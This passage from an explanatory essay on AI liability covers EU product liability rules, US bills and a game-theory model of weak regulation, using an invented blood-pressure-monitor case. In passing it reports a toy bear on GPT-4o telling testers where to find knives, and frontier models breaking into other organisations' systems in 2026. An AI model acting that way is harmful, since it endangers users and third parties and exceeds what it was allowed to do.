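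The argument for including the weights seems stronger. According to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution", and the only practical reason to put a model in a monitor is to execute it. The definition of a component is also broad enough to cover any intangible item.

A developer that sells access through an API has a different argument, that it is a service provider. Article 4 lists providers of related services separately from manufacturers of components, and Article 8 makes only the manufacturers liable. But the recitals treat software as a product even if customers use it as an online service, which makes it hard for the developer to avoid liability this way. No court has ruled on either argument. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that judges will have to work out when software errors justify compensation at all.

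#### Advice as information

Both companies have another possible defence because the man was hurt by following advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though one of its columns gave the wrong length of time for leaving grated horseradish on the skin. The court reasoned that the inaccurate advice was a service unrelated to the printed paper.

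The monitor is different because it measured dangerously low blood pressure and responded unsafely. Interpreting readings is part of what the company sold. The man's lawyer should therefore describe the defect as the device's failure to respond safely to low blood pressure, not as an incorrect sentence. A general chatbot that gave the same advice without any measurements would be a harder case.

### What makes the monitor or the model defective

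Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, regardless of what this man believed. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product and the needs of its intended users. Many people who buy a blood pressure monitor take medicine for their blood pressure, so it is easy to foresee that a user will ask about a tablet.

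A notice that the answers aren't medical advice wouldn't be enough, because according to the recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. In the American version of the penicillin case, a clear warning to the app maker might have protected the model's developer. The European companies also can't avoid liability by arguing that nobody programmed the answer, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

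To hold the model's developer liable, the man must show separately that the model was defective. Whether it was defective depends partly on what the developer offered it for. If the developer advertised the model to makers of health products, people could reasonably expect it to detect a dangerous reading. If the developer's terms forbade medical use, the developer would argue that the monitor maker had misused the model, although foreseeable use includes some kinds of misuse.

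A newer and better model doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective, but it can help show what was possible, as the safer checkpoint did in the penicillin case.

Proof that one copy of a model is defective may help people injured by other copies. One recital allows a court to find a product defective, without examining it, if it belongs to the same production series as a product already proven defective. Every copy of a model version has the same weights, so a judgment about the version in the monitor might help someone injured by another company's product. Countries must publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, and the Commission will keep a database of them. However, the recital was probably written with pacemakers in mind, and a developer would point out that the same model behaves differently under another company's prompt.

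### Who is liable, and for how much

Article 8 makes the monitor's manufacturer liable for defects in the monitor, including defects in any component that the manufacturer built in or agreed to. The developer is also liable if its model was defective and made the monitor defective. A company that puts its own name on someone else's monitor counts as a manufacturer too.

If both companies are liable, their liability is "joint and several", which means the man can collect all of his damages from either one. If his loss is €60,000 and the monitor maker goes bankrupt, the developer would have to pay all of it, even if most people would blame the monitor maker more. The man doesn't have to prove each company's share of the responsibility. The companies can dispute that afterwards under national law and their contract with each other.

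A third person's mistake doesn't reduce what the companies owe him. If his pharmacist had also given him poor advice, he could still recover his full damages from the developer. But his own carelessness could reduce his damages, for example if he had ignored a loud alarm or refused a safety update.

Neither company can limit its liability to him by contract. A clause in the monitor's terms that caps damages at the purchase price would have no effect on this claim, and national law can't impose a cap either.

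Many model developers are outside the EU, where an EU court's order is harder to enforce. In that case, the injured person may also sue the importer of the defective product or component, or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, who might be liable under this rule. It is less clear who counts as the importer of a model that stays on a server in California.

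The man has three years to sue, but the period starts only when he knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the identity of the company he could hold liable. If the monitor maker never disclosed whose model it used, and he could not reasonably have learned the developer's name until two years after the accident, he would have three years from then to sue the developer. His right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 if an injury was slow to appear.

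### Getting the developer's records

The penicillin patient would have needed a court order to see the developer's technical file. Under Article 9, injured people can request such an order, and the court must make the defendant disclose relevant evidence it has once they have presented enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. The man's readings, the monitor's recorded answer and a doctor's statement about the tablet would probably be enough to get an order against the monitor maker.

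The order may cover only what is necessary and proportionate. Courts must consider trade secrets, and can restrict who reads a document or attends a hearing. They can also require a company to present technical evidence in a way people can understand. According to the recitals, an order can cover documents that the company has to create by compiling what it already holds, such as a table of every test in which the model discussed blood pressure. Training a new model goes well beyond compiling, so the man probably couldn't use Article 9 to demand a retraining experiment.

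Article 9 applies only to defendants, which is the more serious limit for tracing. If the man sues only the monitor maker, the maker must hand over its prompt and logs, but it has no records of how the developer trained the model. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. To get the training records, he will usually need to sue the developer too and make a plausible claim against it before seeing them. A few replays through the developer's public API might help him make that claim, if the developer still offers the same version of the model.

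Defendants can ask for evidence as well. The developer might reasonably want the man's medical records, to check whether he would have fainted anyway.

Countries are implementing the disclosure rules differently. The law firm Covington (2025), in a comparison updated in August 2026, reports that Denmark's draft explicitly lets courts order newly compiled documents, while Finland would not require new material or use fines to enforce disclosure. The same developer might therefore have to write a summary for a Danish court but give a Finnish court only its existing files.

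### What a court must presume

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the injured person but provides several presumptions that help them meet it. A defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

| What happens | What the court presumes | In the monitor case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective | The developer refuses to hand over its tests on medication questions |
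| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective | The monitor lacks logging that the law requires |
| The harm came from an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use | The product was defective | The monitor reads "84 over 48" aloud and calls it dangerously high |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage | People often faint after taking such tablets when their blood pressure is low |
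| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Only a study of the model's training could explain the advice |

#### Withheld evidence

The first presumption would apply if the court ordered the developer to disclose its tests on medication questions and the developer refused. The court would then presume that the model was defective, so the man wouldn't have to trace the advice to the reward, document or release decision that produced it, which is the hardest part of most investigations.

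He still has to show that the defect caused his fall. He could try to use the presumption about typical damage, but it applies only once a defect "has been established", and the developer could argue that a presumed defect isn't an established one. Accepting that argument would make the penalty for withholding evidence fairly weak, so a court may well reject it.

Another gap is specific to claims against component makers such as model developers. Under Article 8, the defective component must have made the finished product defective, but Article 10, which covers the link between a defect and the damage, doesn't mention this requirement. A replay could provide the missing evidence. If the monitor gives safe advice with every comparable model and unsafe advice with this one, the model is a likely source of the monitor's defect.

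A developer might avoid this presumption by not testing, because it can't disclose a test that it never ran. Without records, though, it will find it difficult to rebut the other presumptions or prove a defence. The incentive to avoid testing is probably weaker than in an American negligence case, where the developer's knowledge is often central.

#### Technical complexity

The last presumption applies even if the developer discloses everything. The man may not understand thousands of pages of training logs, and an expert could cost more than he would recover. If he faces excessive difficulties in proving his case, he needs to show only that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of his injury. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complexity, and add that a person suing over an AI system shouldn't have to explain what makes the system hard to understand.

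The directive gives no percentage for "likely". Courts in some countries normally require a high degree of probability in civil cases. The retraining test in the penicillin case attributed 60% of omissions to the reward for brevity. That figure alone would probably not meet those courts' ordinary standard, but it could be enough to trigger this presumption. A share of 30% would be much harder to describe as likely.

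Developers can reasonably worry that every case about a language model is complex, so this exception will become the rule. According to the recitals, the burden of proof is not reversed, but the effect may be much the same for a developer that has to disprove a likely defect in a network with billions of weights. The developer is better placed than the man to do so, since it can run the model, inspect the checkpoints and compare rates. It can also dispute that his difficulties of proof are excessive, because there is little need for a presumption if a simple replay settles the matter.

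Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". The directive generally forbids countries from being stricter or more lenient than it is, so courts may have to decide whether their wording is allowed.

### The developer's defences

Article 11 lists the defences, and the company must prove the one it relies on. Two of them matter most to a model's developer.

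#### Blaming the finished product

A component maker isn't liable if the finished product's defect is "attributable to the design of that product" or to instructions that the product's manufacturer gave the component maker. The developer would cite the system prompt, which told the model to encourage people to take their medicines.

The prompt is part of the monitor's design. It is less clearly an instruction to the developer, because the developer's staff may never have read it. The part of the defence about instructions fits a custom order better. If the monitor maker had asked for a model that never suggests calling a doctor, and the developer had trained one, the developer could rely on that request. A standard model sold through an API involves no such request.

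Counterfactual replay can test the part about design. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert asks the man's question 1,000 times in each configuration.

| Configuration | Answers that recommend the tablet |
|---|---|
| The developer's model, without the monitor's prompt | 2% |
| The developer's model, with the prompt | 70% |
| Two comparable models, with the prompt | 5% |

The first two rows support the developer, because the monitor maker's prompt turned a rare mistake into a common one. The third row supports the man, because other models handled the same prompt far better. The developer's model seems unusually likely to follow a general instruction even when a reading shows that doing so is dangerous. Both companies contributed to the defect, and the directive doesn't specify whether a defect is "attributable" to the design when the design is only one of its causes. EU courts tend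 to read exceptions to liability narrowly, which favours the man.

If the comparable models had also recommended the tablet 70% of the time, the man would have little evidence that this one was defective, and the developer would hardly need the defence.

The American component rule requires the injured person to prove more than European law does. In Europe, once the man has shown that a defect in the model made the monitor defective, the developer has to prove that the monitor's design was responsible to avoid liability.

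#### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A company also escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company knew, so a developer can't defend itself by saying it hadn't read the relevant research.

The defence looks weak in the monitor case. A tester who gave the model a few hundred low readings and asked about tablets would have found the problem using methods available to everyone. In a negligence case, it would help the developer that thinking of every question in advance is hard, but this defence depends on whether the defect was discoverable.

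Hidden traits are a better candidate for the defence. Until researchers described subliminal learning in 2025, few developers would have suspected that harmless-looking text from another model could pass on a tendency. But the defence depends on whether the defect could have been discovered, and ordinary tests might have revealed the dangerous behaviour even if nobody could have explained its cause.

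Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product went on the market or while it was under the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If a developer still runs a model through its API in 2029, a court could judge the developer by what people know in 2029. A developer that published the weights in 2027 and can't change anyone's copy has a stronger claim to be judged by what people knew in 2027.

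A developer also can't use the defence that a defect arose only after the sale if the defect came from its own update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while it controlled the software. If the developer had quietly changed the model the week before the accident, it would be liable for the changed version.

Countries may abolish or restrict the defence for undiscoverable defects. According to Covington, Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden are keeping it, some with exceptions. Finland has never had it and doesn't plan to introduce it. A developer could therefore avoid liability in Germany for a defect in a model but be held liable for the same defect in Finland.

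### When fine-tuning makes someone a manufacturer

Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer. The monitor maker is already a manufacturer, so this rule matters more for a company that fine-tunes an existing model and sells the result.

Article 4 first refers to thresholds in product safety law. Where those rules set none, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

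- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Computing power is not a factor in this fallback test, unlike in the EU's indicative test for who must provide documentation about a general-purpose model. A short fine-tuning run can therefore count as a substantial modification if it makes the model dangerous in a new way.

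| Fine-tuning | Probably substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching the model the names of the monitor's buttons | No | The purpose and the hazards stay the same |
| Teaching a general chat model to recommend doses, which its developer never considered | Yes | It has a new purpose and a new hazard |
| Training on medical conversations, as the developer's risk assessment expected | No | The developer foresaw the change |
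| Removing refusals to discuss overdoses | Yes, unless the developer foresaw it | Its performance changes and the risk rises |

Oddly, the third row implies that a developer that carefully considers medical fine-tuning makes the fine-tuner less likely to count as a new manufacturer. But a developer gains little by ignoring an obvious use, because courts consider foreseeable use when they decide whether the original model was defective.

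The modification must also happen outside the original manufacturer's control, and control includes authorising someone else to modify the product. A developer that sells a fine-tuning service and approves each job would probably keep control. The outcome for open models is harder to predict, because an open licence expressly permits everybody to modify the model. Read literally, the rule might leave the developer in control of changes made by people it has never heard of. However, under the recitals, merely making it technically possible to connect another component doesn't count as consent, which suggests by analogy that the developer of an open model wouldn't control those changes.

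A company that modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the damage came from a part it didn't affect. This works well for a refurbished washing machine with an untouched motor, but fine-tuning can alter behaviour throughout a model, so it's difficult to say which part stayed the same. The best available evidence is probably a replay of the same prompts showing that the unmodified model produced the same dangerous advice just as often.

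Fine-tuning that counts as substantial also restarts the ten-year period for the modified model. The same applies to updates. If a maker added a talking language model in 2027 to monitors it had sold in 2025, those monitors would probably become new products under the new directive.

### Open-source models from outside the market

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If a university group had trained the model and posted it online for anyone to use, the man couldn't sue the group under the directive. He could still sue the monitor maker, which is liable for defects in a free model that it builds into something it sells.

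This is hard on a small monitor maker, but it had the chance to test the model and earned money from it. It also leaves the injured man with one company to sue instead of two. If that company has gone bankrupt, he would have to prove negligence under national law against researchers who probably have little money.

Giving software away doesn't necessarily make it non-commercial. Software counts as commercial if its supplier takes money for it, or takes personal data for purposes other than improving its security, compatibility or interoperability. Products that a business gives away in the course of its trade can also fall under the directive. Januschewsky leans towards the view that a free download on a company's website would not be exempt, but isn't certain. A large developer that releases weights to attract customers to its paid services would have difficulty showing that the release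 was non-commercial. It might also have to show that the model is open-source, since the exemption is for software whose source code is openly shared, and many "open" models come without their training code or data.

### What the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. They cannot claim for damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for work, or to data used professionally.

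The man can recover his medical costs and lost wages, because they result from his injury. Whether he can recover for pain and suffering depends on national law. He couldn't recover money he lost by following a chatbot's investment advice, because that would be pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury or property damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) states that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is likewise liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not for purely financial losses the agent causes.

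Discrimination and breaches of privacy also don't create liability under the directive by themselves. If a hiring tool rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, they can't claim compensation under the directive for that alone, even if they can prove that the base model caused the discrimination. They can still rely on discrimination law, data protection law or national negligence rules, but without the directive's disclosure rights and presumptions.

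### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. National law would have determined which losses counted, so victims of discrimination might have benefited.

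The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which came to light in summer 2026, revived the argument. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament on 22 October that split the parties supporting the Commission's president.

Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, which nobody would excuse for being innovative. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on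 their own.

Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and needs less regulation. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had taken a similar position at a summit in Dublin the week before. But the centre-right isn't entirely united. In the same piece, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, names the German conservative Axel Voss among the members who see gaps in the law.

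The phone charger is a poor example for the Socialists and Greens because the new product liability directive already covers AI that injures someone at home. Their case is stronger for the summer's break-ins. The directive protects only individuals harmed by products on the market or in service, but the models were still in testing and the victims included companies. Their case is also stronger for discrimination and financial loss.

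Kokalari can fairly point out that much of the existing law is too new for anyone to know whether it works, and that companies would have to follow another set of rules. But the AI Act does little for people seeking compensation. Authorities can use it to question and fine a developer, but the fine doesn't go to the person who was harmed.

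## Dividing the loss between developer, application maker and deployer

A fine goes to the state, so someone still has to bear the injured person's loss. In the penicillin case, that could be the upstream developer, the app maker, the clinic or, if every claim fails, the patient. Liability law determines who bears the loss first, and the companies can then shift much of it among themselves by contract.

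### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The best-known principle for dividing such losses is the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's 1970 argument that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A company that expects to pay for an injury will usually try to prevent it if prevention costs less than paying. Putting the loss on a company that could have done little to prevent the injury won't stop similar injuries from happening.

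How the loss should be divided can depend on how many applications share the flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer could stop its model from dropping details for $2 million, while each app maker could catch the omissions with its own checks for $50,000. If 20 apps summarise long conversations, it is cheaper for the app makers to act, at a total of $1 million. If 1,000 do, their checks would cost $50 million. With more than 40 such apps, it is cheaper for the developer to fix the model.

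The developer should usually answer for a flaw in the base model's training data, because one repair reaches every application and nobody else can inspect the data. Similarly, the app maker should answer for the stock line in the hospital notes, because it chose those notes and could have searched them in minutes.

The case for making the developer pay is even stronger when it knew of a weakness and didn't warn app makers. Sending a warning takes almost no effort, while without one each app maker would have to rediscover the weakness by itself. But once an app maker has been warned, it can test for the problem, so it may be the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Because a warning can shift the loss to the app maker in this way, developers have a reason to warn about everything in vague terms. A court should give little weight to a warning that the model "may make mistakes",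 because it doesn't help an app maker decide what to test.

When harm comes from reckless use, the user is generally the one who can most easily prevent it. For example, a clinic can easily stop telling its doctors to skip the checks, but a developer could prevent this only by supervising thousands of customers it has never met.

Often more than one precaution is worthwhile, so the principle doesn't identify a single company. If the developer always paid for the whole loss, the clinic would have less reason to check summaries. Courts can instead divide the loss according to fault. Suppose a jury assigns 50% of a $900,000 loss to the developer, 30% to the app maker and 20% to the clinic. In American states where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient loses $270,000 if the app maker is bankrupt. Under joint liability, which the EU's product liability directive uses, the other liable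 companies bear that risk.

### When safety rules apply only downstream

Regulating the finished app seems natural, because the app is what injures people. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show how this can make the app less safe than having no rule at all. Their game has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the app maker or both.
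2. The two companies agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The developer decides how safe to make the base model.
4. The app maker decides how much safety to add.

Either company can drop out, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters, and the companies' profits are

developer: *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

app maker: (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)².

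Here *β*₀ is the safety of the base model and *β*₁ is the safety of the finished app. The developer's share of the revenue is *δ*, each unit of safety brings in revenue *r*, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the cost of safety work. Because the costs are quadratic, each further improvement is more expensive than the last.

The paper's main example sets *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ to 1. If the companies also split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, the app maker adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety it receives, because any further safety would cost it more than it would earn. The developer contributes 0.25 for the same reason, so the finished app has a safety level of 0.50.

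Now the regulator requires only the app maker to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer can stop its safety work entirely, because the app maker has to make up the difference. This costs the app maker 0.49², or about 0.240, and its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit.

| Minimum safety required | Base model | Finished app | Developer's profit | App maker's profit |
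|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the app maker | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1.00 for the app maker | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the app maker | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but when the companies split the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers the app's safety, by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that however the companies divide the revenue, some weak minimum makes the app less safe, as long as each company gets a share. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the developer takes more of the revenue.

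A strict rule, meaning one that sets the minimum at or above the safety the companies would have reached anyway, can't make the app less safe. But as the table shows, a strict rule on the app maker alone lets the developer take all the profit. With suitable minimums for both companies, the app is twice as safe as without regulation and both earn more. The companies couldn't reach this result simply by promising to do their parts, because the app maker would gain by doing less once the developer had finished its part.

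#### How far the result carries over

The economic model assumes that customers pay more for safer products, which is often doubtful when a clinic buys the product and a patient bears the risk. It also assumes that the app maker's safety work can replace the developer's. If the app maker can fix a base model's flaw only at great expense, the developer has to do more of the work itself, or the app maker will drop out and neither will earn anything.

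This version of the game also assumes that the app maker can only add safety, whereas real fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. If the companies respond to the 0.49 rule by renegotiating their revenue split to maximise their joint profit, the developer takes about 88% of the revenue and does nearly as much safety work as before, but the finished app still only reaches 0.49.

The proof is about minimum standards that companies always obey, not compensation after an injury. Liability that fell only on app makers would probably tempt developers in a similar way, but the effect would depend on how often injured people sued and won. The paper has no data on real companies, so it doesn't show how common this danger is.

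#### The case for starting upstream

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reach a similar conclusion on practical grounds in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. They consider only companies that modify a model. Such companies can make it more dangerous by weakening its safeguards or improving its abilities, sometimes without meaning to. In those cases, rules for the original developer may achieve little.

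Regulating everyone who modifies a model is difficult because they range from individuals to large corporations, they live all over the world, and many know too little about the base model to assess what they have changed. Rules also tend to burden small firms more than large ones. But an upstream developer can't predict every modification, and if it is responsible for all of them, it may forbid useful ones.

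Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance for both upstream and downstream developers. They would have any rules for upstream developers cover the risks of later modification, for example by requiring safeguards or limits on fine-tuning. Direct duties would come later, and only for downstream developers that could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This is more cautious than setting minimum standards for both groups at once, but it avoids combining a weak rule for app makers with none for the developer, which backfires in the game.

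### How contracts move the loss

A supplier's terms can shift much of the cost of a harm to another company, regardless of which company the law holds liable. An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses from certain claims. Business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced around the start of 2024 contain indemnities in both directions. Each supplier promised to defend paying customers against claims that its model infringed someone's intellectual property. OpenAI's terms also required customers to cover claims arising from their own applications, which would include most claims by an injured patient.

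Both suppliers also generally capped their liability at what the customer had paid them over the previous twelve months. Suppose the maker of the penicillin app spent $40,000 on the model in that period and has to pay the patient $900,000. Even if the base model caused the omission, such a cap would limit what the app maker could recover from the developer to $40,000, about 4% of its loss. Companies revise their terms often, so an app maker needs the version that applied when the harm occurred.

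A usage policy can help the developer defend itself against liability. If the policy requires a qualified professional to review medical output and the clinic skips the review, the developer can argue that its customer broke the contract and that the harm came from a use the policy prohibited. The argument is much stronger if the developer enforces its policy than if it knowingly takes money from customers who ignore it.

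The patient hasn't signed any of these contracts, so a cap between the companies doesn't limit what she can claim from the developer. The cap does determine which company pays in the end, but a small app maker may go bankrupt before that is settled. Insurance might not cover the loss, because since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add optional wording from the data company Verisk to their general business policies, excluding injuries that arise from generative AI. An app maker could easily discover this exclusion only after an injury. It should read its policy alongside the supplier's terms, because it will have to pay any loss that both exclude.

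A model bill for US states (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) would void any contract requiring another company to indemnify a frontier developer, meaning a developer of the most advanced models. This would help small app makers, though developers would presumably raise their prices to cover the risk. That could be a good result, since buyers would see the cost of a risky model before anyone was hurt.

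### FoloToy and the power to switch off a model

A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can enforce its rules by suspending customers who break them. In November 2025, the consumer group PIRG published tests of FoloToy's talking teddy bear, Kumma, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bear told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and it discussed sexual topics in detail. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy stopped selling the bear during a safety review and put it back on sale later that month.

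OpenAI could act within days without recalling any toys. If FoloToy had downloaded an open model instead, the model's publisher could have complained or threatened to enforce its licence, but it could not have disabled the model in the toys.

A developer's control over its model after release affects who can prevent a harm most easily. An API supplier can monitor use, fix the model for everyone and cut off a careless customer, so it makes sense to expect more of it after release. The publisher of an open model has to do most of its prevention before release. Someone could argue that it should therefore be held responsible for less, or for more because it chose to give up control.

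The suspension also shows that the power to switch off a model does little until somebody notices a problem, since OpenAI acted after outsiders had published their tests. It does not show whether GPT-4o, FoloToy's instructions or missing filters caused the bear's answers. Suddenly cutting off a hospital app could be dangerous, and it could prevent investigators from replaying the failure. A supplier should keep the suspended configuration available for testing.

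### The strict liability debate of autumn 2026

Under strict liability, a company is liable for harm however careful it was. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, compares this to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner pays if the tiger hurts someone. Strict liability gained support after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

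At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm thought state tort law and consumer protection law could already support many civil claims. Criminal hacking laws are harder to use because some require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human offenders.

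#### Incentives and proof

The incentive argument is that a developer facing strict liability must bear the cost of every injury its model causes, so it can't save money by taking only the precautions a court would call reasonable. If another test costs $1 million and would prevent $3 million of harm, the developer should run it even if no competitor does. The developer may also decide not to release a model if the expected harm exceeds what it can earn from the model.

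The argument about proof matters more to the penicillin patient. Under strict liability, she wouldn't have to show that the developer was at fault, for example by ignoring a tester or rejecting a safer checkpoint, so she would need far fewer of its internal records. But she would still have to prove that the base model caused her injury, which is technically harder because it means separating the model's contribution from those of the prompt and the fine-tuning.

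A model bill from the Future of Life Institute would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and exempt companies that deploy or integrate a model, along with users and universities. Injured people would have six years from discovering their injury to sue. A second model bill from the institute would instead treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, except where someone else had substantially altered the model. It also allows joint and several liability along the supply chain. The exception for altered models would bring back the dispute over fine-tuning, which the first bill mostly avoids.

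#### Objections

Kahn raises three objections: strict liability might not work, it could curtail open models, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

Liability could fail because the company held liable can't pay. A developer can't lose more than everything it owns, so a $500 billion judgment deters a $50 billion company no more than a $50 billion judgment would. Smaller companies reach that limit with much smaller judgments. Character.AI, whose chatbot was central to the *Garcia* case, had filed for bankruptcy by mid-October 2026. Lawmakers could require insurance, but that would work only if insurers were willing to sell it.

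The objection about open models is serious because their publishers can't see or stop most later uses. The strict liability bill would make a publisher liable for any model derived from its own, but only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm in the first five years. Even with these limits, a cautious company might keep its weights private. Small app makers would then lose a cheap alternative to the large suppliers, and injured people would lose the chance to have an expert examine the weights without the developer's permission. On the other hand, a company that releases a dangerous model that nobody can recall imposes the risk on people who never agreed to it.

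The effect on market structure is harder to predict. A developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to build the medical app itself, so that it can control the prompt and choose which hospitals use the app. Responsibility would then be easier to trace, because one company would make both the model and the app. But this would also hurt the independent app makers that developer liability was partly meant to protect, and patients might have fewer products to choose from.

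Several Republicans at the hearing emphasised innovation and competition with China. Senator Joni Ernst said the country must keep developing its capabilities and not fall behind. This concern is a better argument against liability for every minor error than against liability for serious injuries, which somebody has to pay for anyway. A major accident could also slow the industry more than a lawsuit would. Still, a developer that pays for every harm but earns only part of a model's benefits could reasonably abandon a model that would do more good than harm.

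### Why liability can discourage testing

Ramakrishnan calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" because lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do, but the developer that tests most carefully may also create the most damaging evidence against itself in a lawsuit.

An invented example shows when a developer would rather not know. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain weakness. Testing for it costs $100,000, fixing it costs $1 million, and leaving it in place causes $3 million of harm. If the developer tests and then fixes whatever it finds, its expected cost is

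$100,000 + 0.2 × $1 million = $300,000.

If it doesn't test, the expected harm is 0.2 × $3 million = $600,000, so society is better off with the test. But suppose injured people can recover only 30% of their losses when there is no internal report to prove carelessness. The developer's expected cost without testing is then only

0.2 × 0.3 × $3 million = $180,000.

It saves $120,000 by staying ignorant.

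Strict liability could correct this, because the developer would owe the full $3 million whether or not it knew. But it works only if injured people can prove what caused their injuries. If the lack of records also prevents them from proving this in 70% of cases, the developer's expected cost returns to $180,000, and it has the same reason not to test.

#### Possible remedies

Ramakrishnan proposes regulation before any harm occurs, with a government body or neutral outside experts making sure that developers investigate. Required tests keep developers from benefiting from ignorance, at least for the risks on the regulator's list. That list probably wouldn't include forgotten allergies, so outside experts would also need to be free to choose some tests themselves.

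Congress could also reward disclosure. The RISE Act, a Senate bill, would protect developers from some lawsuits over professional uses of AI if they published their models' training data information, tests, intended uses, limitations, system prompt and known failure modes. VentureBeat reports that developers would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new flaw. A developer that missed the deadline or acted recklessly would lose the protection.

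The RISE Act would give app makers much of what the EU's documentation rules leave out. Its weakness is that it would move the loss to professionals, such as the doctor who relied on the summary. A doctor can check a treatment plan, but can't easily notice that a summary has left out an allergy. The Act's protection for developers would make more sense if it covered only risks they had disclosed clearly enough for a professional to guard against.

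A narrower option is to stop lawyers from using a developer's internal test results to prove that its model was defective. American federal courts already generally apply such a rule to repairs made after an injury, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. Protecting test results in the same way would encourage testing, but it would also exclude the best evidence in the penicillin case. It would probably be better to make developers keep the results and let courts treat missing ones as evidence against them.

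### The federal proposals

Three proposals in Congress would assign liability for AI, and they differ mainly in which harms they cover.

| Proposal | Developer | Others in the chain | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Liable for careless design, missing warnings, broken express promises and dangerous defects | Deployer liable for substantial modification or intentional misuse, or if nobody can recover from the developer | Bill introduced in the Senate in September 2025 and referred to committee |
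| SAFE AI Act | Liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Not the main target of the liability rule | Discussion draft in the House |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liable for hacking if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known the agent could hack | Operator liable if it knew its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking | Senators announced it on 1 October 2026 |

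#### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley, would help the penicillin patient most. It treats AI systems as products, and their "design" includes the choice of training data, the training and testing, and even unexpected behaviours that appear in the finished system. That would settle several arguments a developer can now make. Harm includes financial and reputational injury as well as physical injury, so the bill covers losses that the EU directive leaves out.

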